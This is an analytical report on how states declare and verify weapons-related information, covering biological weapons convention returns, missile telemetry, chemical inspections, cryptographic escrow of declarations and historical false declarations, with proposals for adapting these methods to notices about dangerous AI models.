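The cover sheet does not settle the matter, because states fill in the "nothing new to declare" box in different ways and the sheet does not reflect both of the questions in part 1 of Form A. The unit takes its statistics from this sheet and has told the members that the inconsistencies make it difficult to produce accurate data. A reader who finds "nothing new" must also consult an earlier return, which may have been incomplete.

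Shearer and colleagues found widespread concern about omissions and errors, some of them deliberate. Several people thought that governments share only what they choose to and are unlikely to report anything incriminating or not already available elsewhere. But a missing laboratory can have an innocent explanation, such as a mistranslated term or an official who did not know it existed. No formal process exists for asking a state about a gap. Members can consult one another under Article V of the convention, but few delegations said they had followed up on returns even informally.

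Outsiders could look for gaps by comparing declared laboratories with scientific papers and research institutes' websites, but most returns are not public. In 2023 the public could read only 31 of the 104 returns that Shearer and colleagues counted, or about 30%, although all members could read every one. The public share was about 35% in August 2025, about the same as between 2017 and 2021.

Secrecy may explain some of the restrictions, but not all. Several people told the researchers that governments release similar or more sensitive information in other international reports. Some governments may have chosen the restricted option years ago and never reconsidered it. Multiple delegations suggested letting states withhold only the sensitive parts of a return and publish the rest.

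### Returns that nobody reads

The unit may count returns but has no mandate to analyse their content. That leaves analysis to each government, and most have little time for it. In the 2024 survey, 29% of the officials who prepared returns said they never looked at other countries' returns, and another 30% said they hardly ever did. Only 7%, or about four people, said they read them regularly.

These figures probably exaggerate the neglect, because the survey did not cover intelligence analysts or other specialists who might read returns. Shearer and colleagues found that even well-resourced governments tend to read selectively, for example the returns of neighbours or states they suspect. This can be a sensible use of limited staff, but readers who look mainly at states they already suspect may miss a surprising change elsewhere. Smaller governments may see no analysis beyond the unit's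 participation figures.

Language is another obstacle. Two thirds of the documents submitted between 2017 and 2021 were in English, and the rest were in the other five official UN languages. One person told the researchers that professionally translating all the returns would cost about US$1 million a year, nearly half the convention's annual budget. The unit's website has offered automatic translation since 2024, but governments restrict most returns, and when the service was announced it covered only public ones because it sends the text to outside software.

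The most direct remedy would be to have the unit summarise the returns. At the August 2025 meeting, Switzerland supported a proposal for the unit to compile factual information from them, so that members could follow trends as well as totals. Iran asked where the information would come from and insisted that it exclude open sources. That restriction would stop the unit from using scientific papers or press reports to check a declaration. A simple summary could still show members which laboratories a state had added or dropped since the previous year.

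Among the surveyed officials, 77% saw value in discussing returns collectively. But Shearer and colleagues also heard a warning that a state that expects an audit may decide it is safer not to file, so several people wanted any questions to be informal and friendly.

### Do easier forms carry less information?

The cover sheet introduced in 1991 allows a state with nothing to report to submit a nil return, much like the nil form later adopted under the Hague Code. The number of returns did not rise quickly. Members filed 43 in 1991 and between 39 and 42 in each of the next three years. The effect of the nil option is hard to isolate because the conference that introduced it also added three new subjects, which meant more work for states that had something to report.

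Electronic filing also explains little of the recent growth. States have been able to file online since 2019, but only 30 of the 102 returns received by mid-August 2025 came through the website, and most governments still send theirs by email. Some delegations warned against making the website compulsory because that could exclude governments that can only use other methods.

Japan has promoted a step-by-step approach in which a new filer begins with the forms it can manage. The filer might submit only Form E, the summary of its laws, in the first year and add other forms as it gathers the information. The members had already agreed in 2012 and 2013 that an imperfect first return should have no negative consequences.

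CBW Events raises the main objection to simplification: forms with less detail may be easier to complete but less useful to read. This is a strong argument against shortening the forms for everyone, but a weaker one against the step-by-step approach, because even one form from a state that would otherwise submit nothing gives other members more information. The risk is that capable states use the same option to avoid harder questions, or that new filers never get past Form E. In August 2025 delegations therefore described partial returns as a transition to full returns, but they set no deadline for completing a full return.

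Members could also spend less time on Form C, which adds little because databases already make most scientific publications easy to find, and more on describing their research programmes. But every addition takes work too. Bhutan, a small country that filed every year from 2017 to 2021, told the meeting that the main obstacle was a lack of resources, not of political will.

Training has the best record of the remedies, though the evidence comes mainly from the office that provides it. Between 2022 and August 2025 the unit held 55 training events with participants from 145 member states. The number of members that had never filed fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025. Nine states filed for the first time in the first seven and a half months of 2025, compared with one in all of 2020. The unit credits its own outreach and growing interest among governments. The timing supports this explanation,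 but participation had been rising slowly for more than a decade before the training began. Feakes warned that the gains could be reversed, because most of the money comes from voluntary contributions.

### The Working Group's provisional agreement

The convention's members have been discussing changes to the system in a Working Group since 2023. Russia wants states to declare military biological work they do abroad and to include animal vaccine plants in Form G. Some of the people Shearer and colleagues interviewed saw merit in parts of this proposal, but several considered it politically motivated and feared it would cast suspicion on legitimate cooperation with poorer countries. Other delegations preferred voluntary measures outside the forms, such as inviting foreign experts to review a country's work.

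On 21 August 2026 the group provisionally agreed on the section of its draft report about confidence-building measures. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) describes a compromise, drafted by Peru, between changes to the forms and voluntary measures. Iran and the United States asked for more time, and the group accepted an updated version that afternoon. According to the UN transcript, Australia also hesitated, saying its delegation was too small to follow all the informal talks at once.

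CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that the agreement will count only if the members accept the whole report. The group works by consensus, so one government can block the report, and disputes remain over verification and the funding of international cooperation. The final session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. If the members accept the report, it will go to a review conference in 2027, and governments will probably still use the existing forms for the returns due that April.

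## How declarations protect secrets

A government that reveals enough to reassure its rivals may also show them where it is weak. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this trade-off between transparency and security is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspectors who visit a military base to look for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. Written declarations carry the same risk, because a rival could use a list of secret sites to choose targets.

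### When no level of openness works

Coe and Vaynman model two states, one of which could secretly arm while the other monitors it. Let t be the chance that monitoring reveals secret arming in a given period. A deal has to meet two conditions:

- Transparency: t ≥ t_min, the lowest level that deters cheating.
- Security: t ≤ t_max, the highest level that is safe for the monitored state.

If t_min is higher than t_max, no level of monitoring satisfies both.

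The value of t_min depends on how tempting it is to cheat. Leaving out the discount that the model applies to future gains, the monitored state will keep its promise if

S × [p + t(1 − p)] ≥ pG − c

Here p is the chance that one period of secret work produces the weapon, and c is the cost of that work. G is how much better off the state would be with the weapon than with punishment. S is the reward for compliance, which the state loses if the other side detects the work or the weapon appears. If p is 0.1, c is 1, G is 40 and S is 5, the right-hand side is 3 and t must be at least 0.56.

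The upper limit depends on what else the monitors learn. Let W(t) be what the monitoring state could expect from attacking or starting an arms race with the information it has gained. Let R be what the monitored state could expect from shutting the monitors out and arming openly. A deal can hold only if W(t) + R is no larger than V, the total value the two states share under it. Suppose V is 100 and R is 45:

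- If W(t) = 40 + 20t, monitoring is safe up to t = 0.75, so any level from 0.56 to 0.75 will work.
- If W(t) = 40 + 40t, because each visit exposes twice as much, the limit falls to about 0.38. No deal is possible, although both states would gain from one.

These figures are invented and hold S and G constant, but they show that the obstacle is what monitors learn beyond whether the state is arming. If they learned only whether it was arming, W would not rise with t, and the two sides could always find a suitable level. Coe and Vaynman report in an online appendix that their main results also hold when both states can arm.

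The model concerns agreements that limit weapons. A duty to notify sets no limits, so a state may gain less by breaking it, and less monitoring might be enough. But a state that hopes to surprise its rivals would still be tempted to stay silent.

### Iraq, warships and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman support their argument with cases from three periods. Iraq obstructed UN weapons inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War, although it had suspended its banned programmes by 1996. Almost all the visits it obstructed were to sensitive sites such as Saddam Hussein's palaces and the premises of the Special Security Office, which both concealed weapons work and guarded Saddam. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime. Senior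 American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

Between the world wars, the naval powers limited large warships without inspections, because spies and the press could easily discover a battleship under construction. They reached no agreement on armies or air forces, where limits would have required inspectors. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how low its stocks of war material had fallen. France might then have stopped believing that Britain could protect it.

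The most useful Cold War case is the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, because the same two governments had already failed once. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept such inspections either. In the second round they proposed access to just one missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

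The sensor made monitoring safer, but the Soviet leadership had also changed its mind about the danger after concluding that the military opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Political leaders can therefore change their estimate of t_max even when the technology stays the same, which makes it hard to separate the trade-off from politics. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open to a deal before the information problem matters. Vaynman's later book, as summarised in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, argues that domestic changes, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make agreements between adversaries possible.

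Coe and Vaynman add that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. That figure shows how important the cases were, but it doesn't measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

### Technologies with civilian twins

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) attribute this to two features of a technology. The first is how easily outsiders can distinguish military from civilian uses, which determines how closely they have to look. The second is integration, meaning how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors who examine a widely used technology are more likely to learn about things the agreement does not cover.

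They applied these measures to 24 technologies. Some count more than once because they changed over time, which gives 29 cases. The table shows the general pattern with some examples.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with various kinds of monitoring | Warships and aircraft: agreements with no inspections or restricted ones |
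| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones and satellites since 1970: no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand corner a "dead zone". Of its five cases, only modern biotechnology produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons show how the two problems combine. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. American negotiators insisted that the shuttle would never attack satellites but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify this. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the disclosures needed to verify compliance with a ban could pose an unacceptable risk.

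Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone too. Telling whether an AI system is military or civilian would require access to its inner workings, which could reveal secrets about many other weapons and products. They suggest agreements on how states behave instead of what states possess.

Their prediction is based on only five cases in the dead zone, and the two researchers rated the technologies themselves. The prediction also fits a ban on military AI better than a duty to notify. A model that can break into protected networks crosses a capability threshold regardless of who owns it, so the notifying state would not have to prove that the model is civilian. The second problem would remain, because test results for one widely used model could expose weaknesses in everything built on it.

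### Missile test data

Negotiators can protect secrets in a declaration by limiting what it contains, as with the yield bands for nuclear tests, or who can read it, as with restricted returns under the Biological Weapons Convention. The American and Russian rules on missile telemetry limited both.

Telemetry is the set of measurements that a missile broadcasts during a test flight. *New START Treaty and Telemetry* (2010), a fact sheet from the US government's Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, gives acceleration, temperature and stage separation times as examples. The testing state uses the data to assess the missile's performance, and a foreign government that picks up the broadcast can do the same unless the testing state encrypts it.

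START I, the 1991 strategic arms treaty, required both sides to share nearly all of this information. The protocol, which FAS's *Protocol on Telemetric Information* reproduces with later amendments, gave a testing state 65 days after each flight to hand over:

- tapes of everything the missile had broadcast
- a description of the data format, so that the other side could read most of the signals
- the missile's acceleration, at least five times a second and normally to within a tenth of a metre per second squared.

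If a tape was incomplete or unreadable, the recipient could complain, and within 30 days the testing state had to explain the fault or supply a new copy.

The protocol also protected some secrets. A state could encrypt signals only in tests of former or retired missile types and in at most two tests a year of one current type. Even then, it could encrypt only signals from the front section, which carries the warheads, and only after it had separated from the rest of the missile. Neither side had to explain the format of signals from re-entry vehicles, which carry the warheads back through the atmosphere, so the recipient might have those signals on tape without the information needed to read them. Under the U.S. State Department's *Releasability of Telemetric Information*, an annex to the protocol, the recipient could not publish the data unless both sides agreed.

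New START required much less. According to the telemetry annex on the U.S. Department of Defense website, a state had to identify in its launch notice any flight whose data it might share, and it could not encrypt or block the signals from that flight. On other flights, it could use any method to hide the signals. The two sides did not exchange data from re-entry vehicles. The Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Decision on the Number of Launches of ICBMs and SLBMs* (2012) limited the first exchange to data from one launch by each side. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Land and Sea Exchange* reports the same number for the following year.

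Telemetry from one flight a year is a poor basis for following a missile programme, especially when the testing state can choose its least revealing flights. But according to the American fact sheet, neither side needed telemetry to verify New START. If that was right, other checks provided enough transparency, and sharing telemetry from every flight would have added risk with little benefit. How much data a state should share depends on what the recipient has to check, so an AI notice might need only the result for one dangerous capability, with enough detail about the test to interpret it.

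### Inspectors who see part of a plant

States can send telemetry tapes by diplomatic bag, but some declarations have to be checked on site. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires members to declare certain chemical plants and open them to inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. A plant may use ingredients of a nerve agent to make ordinary products, and its production methods can be valuable. Vaynman and Volpe note that chemical companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets.

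The convention's confidentiality annex lets a state mark the information it supplies as confidential. The organisation's staff may then see this information only if their work requires it, and they must sign secrecy agreements.

The rules for visits are more unusual. A member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection, and the inspected state may respond with managed access, which means that it negotiates what the inspectors can see. It may take the following steps, among others:

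- remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers
- limit chemical analysis to whether banned or controlled chemicals, or traces of their breakdown, are present
- let inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them.

A state that holds something back must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion in another way, so that managed access does not become a simple right to refuse.

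Visiting testers could examine an AI model on similar terms. They might choose questions at random from an agreed set and see only the scores, without access to the model's internal values or training data. The host could cheat by presenting a weaker model, so the testers would also need a way to confirm which model they were examining.

In principle, an international inspectorate can also protect a state's secrets, because its inspectors see everything but tell other states only whether that state has complied. Coe and Vaynman warn that this works only if both sides trust the inspectors to report violations and to keep spies out. Spies reportedly infiltrated the UN teams in Iraq.

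### A sealed declaration opened in stages

*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, by Philippe, Glaser and Felten, proposes that a state fix the full contents of its declaration at the start, but keep the secret information itself and reveal it in stages. Glaser and Philippe had explored the idea for counting warheads in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (2017). The later paper addresses North Korea, which has been reluctant to give the United States a list of its nuclear sites because the list could become a target list if talks failed.

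The method uses a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Anyone who has the text can calculate its hash. With a secure function, nobody can in practice recover an unpredictable text from its hash or find two texts with the same hash. A government can therefore publish a text's hash today and reveal the text years later, and anyone can then check that the text has not changed.

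Philippe and colleagues divide the map into 151,200 points, roughly a mile apart, and give each its own entry, which either describes a site or records that there is none. Separate entries let North Korea reveal one site at a time, whereas a single hash of the whole declaration would force it to reveal everything at once. A computer hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one top hash remains. North Korea hands over only the top hash. To open an entry later, it reveals the text and 18 other hashes, which are enough to recalculate the top one.

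Locations without a site also have entries, so opening one entry does not reveal how many other sites exist. If the United States suspected an undeclared site, it could send the coordinates and ask North Korea to open the entry for that location. If the entry listed a site, it could be inspected later, but an empty entry would lead to a special inspection. This would give North Korea a reason to list every site from the start.

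Hash functions can become insecure over time. For example, researchers produced two different documents with the same hash under SHA-1, an older standard. Philippe and colleagues suggest combining several hash functions so that the declaration stays protected if at least one of them remains secure.

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) extends the approach with zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that figures obey a treaty limit without revealing them. UNIDIR's *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) describes a version that needs no treaty partner. A state would promise to limit its deployed missiles and submit a protected declaration of its silos. Public random numbers would then select silos, and the state would show through satellite imagery that they were empty.

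### Sealing an AI evaluation report

Suppose states A and B agree to seal a report on every large new AI model. State A has tested a model for dangerous skills but does not want B to see all the results.

1. On 1 March, B sends A a new random number that A could not have predicted.
2. A divides its report into eight parts. Part 1 identifies the model, part 2 gives the test dates, and part 3 gives the result for breaking into computer networks. The other parts contain further results or are blank.
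3. A adds B's number and a different secret number to each part and calculates the hash. Without the secret number, B could hash "threshold crossed" and "threshold not crossed" and see which one matched.
4. A combines the eight hashes into four, then two, then one.
5. On 4 March, A signs the top hash electronically and sends it to B, which records when it arrived.
6. In October, B asks about the model's ability to break into networks. A sends part 3, with both random numbers and three other hashes. B recalculates the top hash and finds that it matches.

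The match proves that A sealed the exact wording of part 3 between 1 and 4 March. A could not have sealed it earlier without B's number, and could not have changed it after B had the hash. The other seven parts remain secret. If B later claims that A invented the result during a dispute, A can prove that the text existed in March.

A matching hash does not prove that the tests took place on the dates in part 2, because A could have sealed old results with B's new number. It also does not prove that the report is true. A could run weak tests, test a less capable model or invent a score, then seal the false report the same way. A matching hash also would not reveal that A had another model it never reported.

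A could also seal a true report and a false one under different model names, then open whichever suited it. The agreement would need to limit each model to one report and provide a way to check the model's identity. Philippe and colleagues suggest that each periodic commitment should include a hash of the previous one, so that a state cannot later disown part of its record. But A could still refuse to open part 3, and B could not tell whether A was hiding a violation or protecting a legitimate secret.

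In the North Korean proposal, inspections provide the evidence that the declaration is true. For AI, part 1 could include a hash of the model's weights, which would let visiting testers confirm that they had the declared model before repeating the tests.

Special hardware might provide another check. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a proposed processor that would let others verify claims about how an AI chip had been used. Rival states would first have to trust its design and oversee its manufacture. Even a reliable record of the computation would not show whether A's tests were demanding enough to reveal a dangerous skill.

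### What a notice reveals by arriving

On 4 March, B learned that A had a model large enough to fall under the agreement, although every part of the report was still sealed. If more hashes arrive in June and August, B can start to estimate how quickly A's developers are working. Coe and Vaynman warn that even voluntary reports "may enable unintended inferences" about information a state has not disclosed.

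*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) raises the same concern about monitoring AI chips. A series of brief compliance reports could reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments. A rival could combine the reports with satellite images and data on electricity use and hiring, or keep them until it had better tools for analysis. Daley calls for "filterability", a design that separates proof of compliance from other information and lets the monitored state check what the other side has kept, but accepts that some information will still leak.

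State A could hide when it has a new model by sending B a hash on the first day of every month and sealing a blank report when it had nothing to declare. B could not tell which hashes were of real reports, and the hash for a model tested on 2 March would not arrive until 1 April. This might be acceptable for preserving evidence, but it would not work as a warning. To warn B that a model has crossed a threshold, A has to reveal the crossing, and the date of the notice gives B an idea of how far A's developers have got.

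## False declarations and how they were found out

A state can seal a false declaration as easily as a true one, so its rivals still need a way to detect lies. Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and Syria each filed false declarations about their weapons and kept at least part of the truth hidden for years. Much of the proof came from people and documents that those governments no longer controlled.

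### The weight of the Bismarck

Between the world wars, naval treaties limited the size of battleships and required governments to declare the ones they built. The 1922 Washington treaty limited them to 35,000 tons standard displacement, the weight of a ship without fuel or reserve boiler water. Its five members had to tell one another when they laid a new keel and give the ship's displacement, length, width and draught (the depth of the hull below the waterline). The 1936 London treaty required such details at least four months before builders laid the keel.

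Germany belonged to neither treaty but made parallel agreements with Britain. In June 1935, in the notes reproduced in *Anglo-German Naval Agreement*, it agreed to limit its fleet to 35% of the combined fleets of the British Commonwealth. In 1937 the two governments promised to send each other full details of their building programmes at least four months ahead. German shipbuilders had laid Bismarck's keel in July 1936, before the four-month rule existed, but Germany declared the ship at 35,000 tons, exactly the Washington limit.

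Bismarck actually weighed nearly 41,700 tons, about 19% more than declared, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website. If Germany understated the weight of Bismarck's sister ship Tirpitz by as much, it hid some 13,400 tons in total that should have counted towards the 35% limit.

Foreigners could see that Germany was building a huge battleship, but they could not weigh it. Bismarck was about 814 feet long and 118 feet wide, and a hull that size sits only about a foot deeper for every extra 1,800 tons. The hidden 6,700 tons therefore added less than four feet of draught. To be sure of the weight, a foreign navy needed the builders' plans or a measurement of the ship with a known load.

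The false figure also made Germany look compliant. In November 1937 the British naval correspondent Hector Bywater took it from a German naval yearbook, and the report (*German Navy*, Papers Past) added that the building programme conformed to the agreed ratio. *Third Launched?*, a January 1940 dispatch in Papers Past, still gave both ships 35,000 tons four months into the war. Germany could have corrected the figure in June 1938, when it agreed with Britain to raise the limit for new battleships to 45,000 tons, but a correction would have exposed the lie and used up more of Germany's quota.

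Germany did follow the notification procedure in December 1938, when it gave notice that it intended to use certain rights under the 1935 agreement, which allowed it to match Britain's submarine tonnage. Admiralty officials went to Berlin to discuss the notice, according to Papers Past's *Naval Rights*. This showed Britain that the procedure was working, but not that the figures Germany declared were true.

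In 1946, ten years after work on Bismarck began, the Nuremberg tribunal found that Germany had falsified the displacement of its largest ships by 20%, according to the judgment reproduced by PHDN. By then it was too late for a diplomatic response. Hitler had renounced the naval agreement in April 1939, blaming British "encirclement", according to Papers Past. In May 1941 Bismarck sank the British battlecruiser Hood, and the Royal Navy sank Bismarck three days later.

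### The Soviet biological returns

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and soon afterwards expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an officially civilian network of institutes and factories, where scientists developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. The Soviet Union left this programme out of its declarations, starting with the first exchange in 1987.

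In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the network. Western governments had been suspicious for years, partly because of a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk that killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials had blamed contaminated meat. Pasechnik could explain what the scientists in the institutes were trying to make, which satellite photographs could not show.

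The British and American governments therefore learned the truth roughly two years after the first false return, but did not publish it. They raised the matter privately with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and in January 1991 their experts visited four of the institutes, where their hosts denied any weapons work. Russia publicly confirmed the programme in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed. President Boris Yeltsin banned it by decree in April and said in May that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. In its return that year, Russia admitted on the new form for past weapons programmes that offensive work had continued until March 1992.

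In September 1992 Russia agreed with Britain and the United States to open biological sites to visits. Foreign experts saw several civilian sites but never the military laboratories, and the visits stopped in the mid-1990s. The US State Department says in its compliance reports that Russia's returns since 1992 have not satisfactorily documented whether it destroyed the Soviet weapons or converted them to peaceful use. Since 2021 the department has also said that Russia has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

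There is little doubt about the earlier deception, because Russia admitted it. The current charge is harder to judge because the public reports give hardly any of the evidence. The long dispute over Soviet nuclear test yields is a reason not to accept such a charge on one government's word.

### Syria's chemical weapons declaration

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin hit Eastern Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, reportedly killing more than 1,000 people (UN News, 2025). The United States threatened air strikes, and within weeks President Bashar al-Assad's government joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 27 production facilities. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verified the destruction of every declared facility. All the declared chemicals that left Syria in 2014 were destroyed abroad.

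Inspectors checked Syria's declaration from early on, unlike the German and Soviet ones. From 2014 the OPCW's Declaration Assessment Team questioned Syrian officials about gaps and contradictions. By October 2024 the team had documented 26 unresolved issues, and Syria had amended its declaration 20 times, according to SNHR, a Syrian human rights group. In the amendments, Syria acknowledged previously undisclosed parts of its programme.

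Some of the first omissions may have been mistakes, but suspicion grew as Syria's explanations changed. In 2016 the OPCW's head, Ahmet Üzümcü, complained that many of Syria's answers were "not scientifically or technically plausible", according to Al-Bab's *OPCW chief meets Syrian leader* (2025). Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) reports that in 2021 Syria refused a visa to a member of the OPCW's team who had visited repeatedly over the previous seven years, and ignored questions about why it had moved certain cylinders without authorisation.

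Inspectors could establish that the declaration was unreliable, but they could not find out what was missing until rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The new government let them visit suspected sites, interview former weapons experts and copy documents. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that Syria had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons, and that more than 100 others may have been involved. By May 2026 inspectors had visited more than 20 of these. At one site, samples from buried barrels contained chemical warfare agents.

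According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2026), the interviews supported its earlier conclusion that Assad's government had not declared the whole programme. In May 2026, more than twelve years after Syria joined the convention, inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several sites. Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* reports that Syria's ambassador to the OPCW counted more than 70, along with ingredients for sarin and equipment for mixing it. The OPCW has confirmed the find but not the exact count.

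The SNHR distinguishes between an incomplete declaration and a deliberately false one. An official might forget a single drum of chemicals, but weapons and equipment at several undeclared sites are hard to explain as an oversight.

In July 2020 the OPCW's council gave Assad's government 90 days to declare the facilities behind three attacks in March 2017 and to resolve the open questions. It did neither, and in April 2021 the convention's members suspended several of Syria's rights, including its vote. Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons* calls the loss of the vote unprecedented.

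The new government began to correct Syria's declaration. In June 2026 it added a production facility, two stores and hidden munitions, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. Syria regained its rights on 9 July, and in August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 unfilled bombs.

Only seven of the 26 issues have been resolved, so UN News (2026) was too optimistic in describing the May discovery as closing a long-standing gap in Syria's account. Assad's officials hid or destroyed records, and 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo before inspectors could deal with them. Syria's ambassador told Arms Control Today (*New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, 2026) that he doubts a completely accurate declaration will ever be possible. The OPCW is also short of money and planned to pause its deployments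 to Syria in December, according to The Times of Israel (*Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, 2026).

### What a declaration adds when the declarer may lie

Lies that nobody has exposed cannot appear among these cases, so the cases may make exposure look more likely than it is. Someone who reads a new declaration does not know which kind of state wrote it. Bayes' rule shows how far the declaration should change the reader's estimate. If H means that a state has a hidden weapons programme and N that it files a nil return, the rule is:

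P(H | N) = P(N | H) × P(H) / [P(N | H) × P(H) + P(N | not H) × P(not H)]

P(H) is the reader's estimate, before seeing the return, of the chance that the state has a hidden programme. P(H | N) is the reader's estimate after seeing a nil return. P(N | H) is the chance that a state with a hidden programme files a nil return.

Imagine 1,000 states that must list their high-containment laboratories every year. The numbers are invented.

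- **100 states have a hidden weapons programme**, each in one such laboratory. Of these, 80 file a nil return and 20 file nothing.
- **900 states have no weapons programme.** Of these, 720 have no such laboratory and file a nil return. The other 180 have one for ordinary research. 170 of them declare it, but officials in the other 10 overlook it and also file a nil return.

Before any return arrives, the chance that a given state has a hidden programme is 10%. After a nil return, it is

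(0.80 × 0.10) / (0.80 × 0.10 + 0.81 × 0.90) = 0.099

The return lowers the estimate only from 10% to 9.9%, because dishonest states file one 80% of the time and honest states 81% of the time.

Suppose a foreign government's satellites and informants find half of all the laboratories, regardless of who owns them or what they are for.

| What the reader knows | States with a hidden programme | Honest states | Chance of a hidden programme |
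|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| The state filed a nil return | 80 | 730 | 9.9% |
| A search found a laboratory, and no declaration system exists | 50 | 90 | 36% |
| The state filed a nil return, and a search found a laboratory | 40 | 5 | 89% |
| The state filed a nil return, and a search found nothing | 40 | 725 | 5% |

Without declarations, finding a laboratory is weak evidence that a state has something to hide, because most of the laboratories found belong to honest states. The same discovery is stronger evidence when the state has filed a nil return, declaring that it has no such laboratories. Nearly all honest owners have declared theirs, so an undeclared laboratory probably belongs to a state with something to hide. A nil return is therefore almost worthless as evidence until other evidence contradicts it.

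This works only if honest states prepare their declarations carefully. If officials overlooked 90 of the 180 ordinary laboratories instead of 10, the search would find 45 of them, along with the 40 that belong to dishonest states. Only 47% of contradictions would then point to a hidden programme. Careless declarations therefore make it easier for a dishonest state to pass off an omission as a mistake, as Syria could at first.

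The risk of exposure can also make a nil return more informative. If 50 of the 80 liars decided that a false return was too dangerous and filed nothing, a nil return would lower the estimate to about 4%. Filing nothing would then look suspicious, but only where honest states usually file, and many members of the Biological Weapons Convention don't. A state that expects exposure might also tell the truth just beforehand, which may be why Iran declared its plant at Fordow four days before three governments revealed it.

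A government's statement that none of its developers has an AI model above a capability threshold would have the same weakness as a nil return. It would be more credible if a departing employee or tests on a released model could later show that it was false.

### Cover for a hidden programme, or a record to check

Critics can argue that a false declaration is worse than none because it helps keep a programme hidden. After the OPCW certified that Syria's declared chemical weapons were gone, people claimed on social media that Syria had none left, according to Al-Bab, but the certification applied only to what Syria had declared. Defence24 argues that the 2013 agreement reduced international pressure on Syria while part of the programme remained outside international oversight.

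The attacks also continued. OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped a gas cylinder on a cave system at Kafr Zeita in October 2016, two years after the declared stockpile had left the country. Bywater's 1937 report shows the same effect on a smaller scale, since a false tonnage figure led a newspaper to tell readers that Germany was keeping to the agreement.

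Defenders of declarations can reply that a false one still commits a government to specific claims that others can test. In Syria, inspectors could ask about particular chemicals and sites, and each new admission showed that the previous version had been incomplete. When the members suspended Syria's rights, they could cite questions about its declaration that it had failed to answer. The partly false declaration also led to the destruction of about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which Assad's forces might otherwise have kept.

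The reply is much weaker for Bismarck. Germany's figure was on record for years, but Britain had no agreed way to check it, and the tribunal confirmed that it was false only after the war. The Soviet returns fall in between. They helped to show that the concealment was deliberate, but the weapons programme already violated the convention, so the false returns added little to the charge. Russia's 1992 admission has been more useful because other governments can compare later returns with it.

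The cases suggest that a false declaration does the most harm when nobody is responsible for checking it. A checking body can also make a false declaration less effective as cover by stating what it has not verified. The OPCW's regular reports on Syria repeated that the country's declaration could not be considered accurate and complete, so governments that read them had no good reason to believe that Syria had given up all its chemical weapons.

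## Which AI events could trigger a notice

Inspectors in Syria could compare the government's declaration with physical objects such as barrels, bombs and buildings, but an AI model is a set of computer files whose abilities change as its developer trains it further or gives it new tools. Two governments could disagree in good faith about whether a notice was due unless their agreement specifies exactly which event requires one. The table lists four candidate events.

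| Event | When it occurs | Who knows | What an outsider can observe | Kind of trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned training run above a compute level | Before the model exists | The developer's managers and whoever supplies the chips | A data centre and its power supply, but not the purpose of the run | Activity |
| Evaluation result above a capability level | During or after training | The developer's staff and any outside testers | Nothing, unless somebody publishes the result | Achievement |
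| Internal use | When staff put the model to work, possibly before testing is complete | The developer's staff | Very little | Activity |
| Release | When customers get access | The customers, and usually the public | How the model behaves with its safeguards on | Activity |

### The European Union's two-week rule

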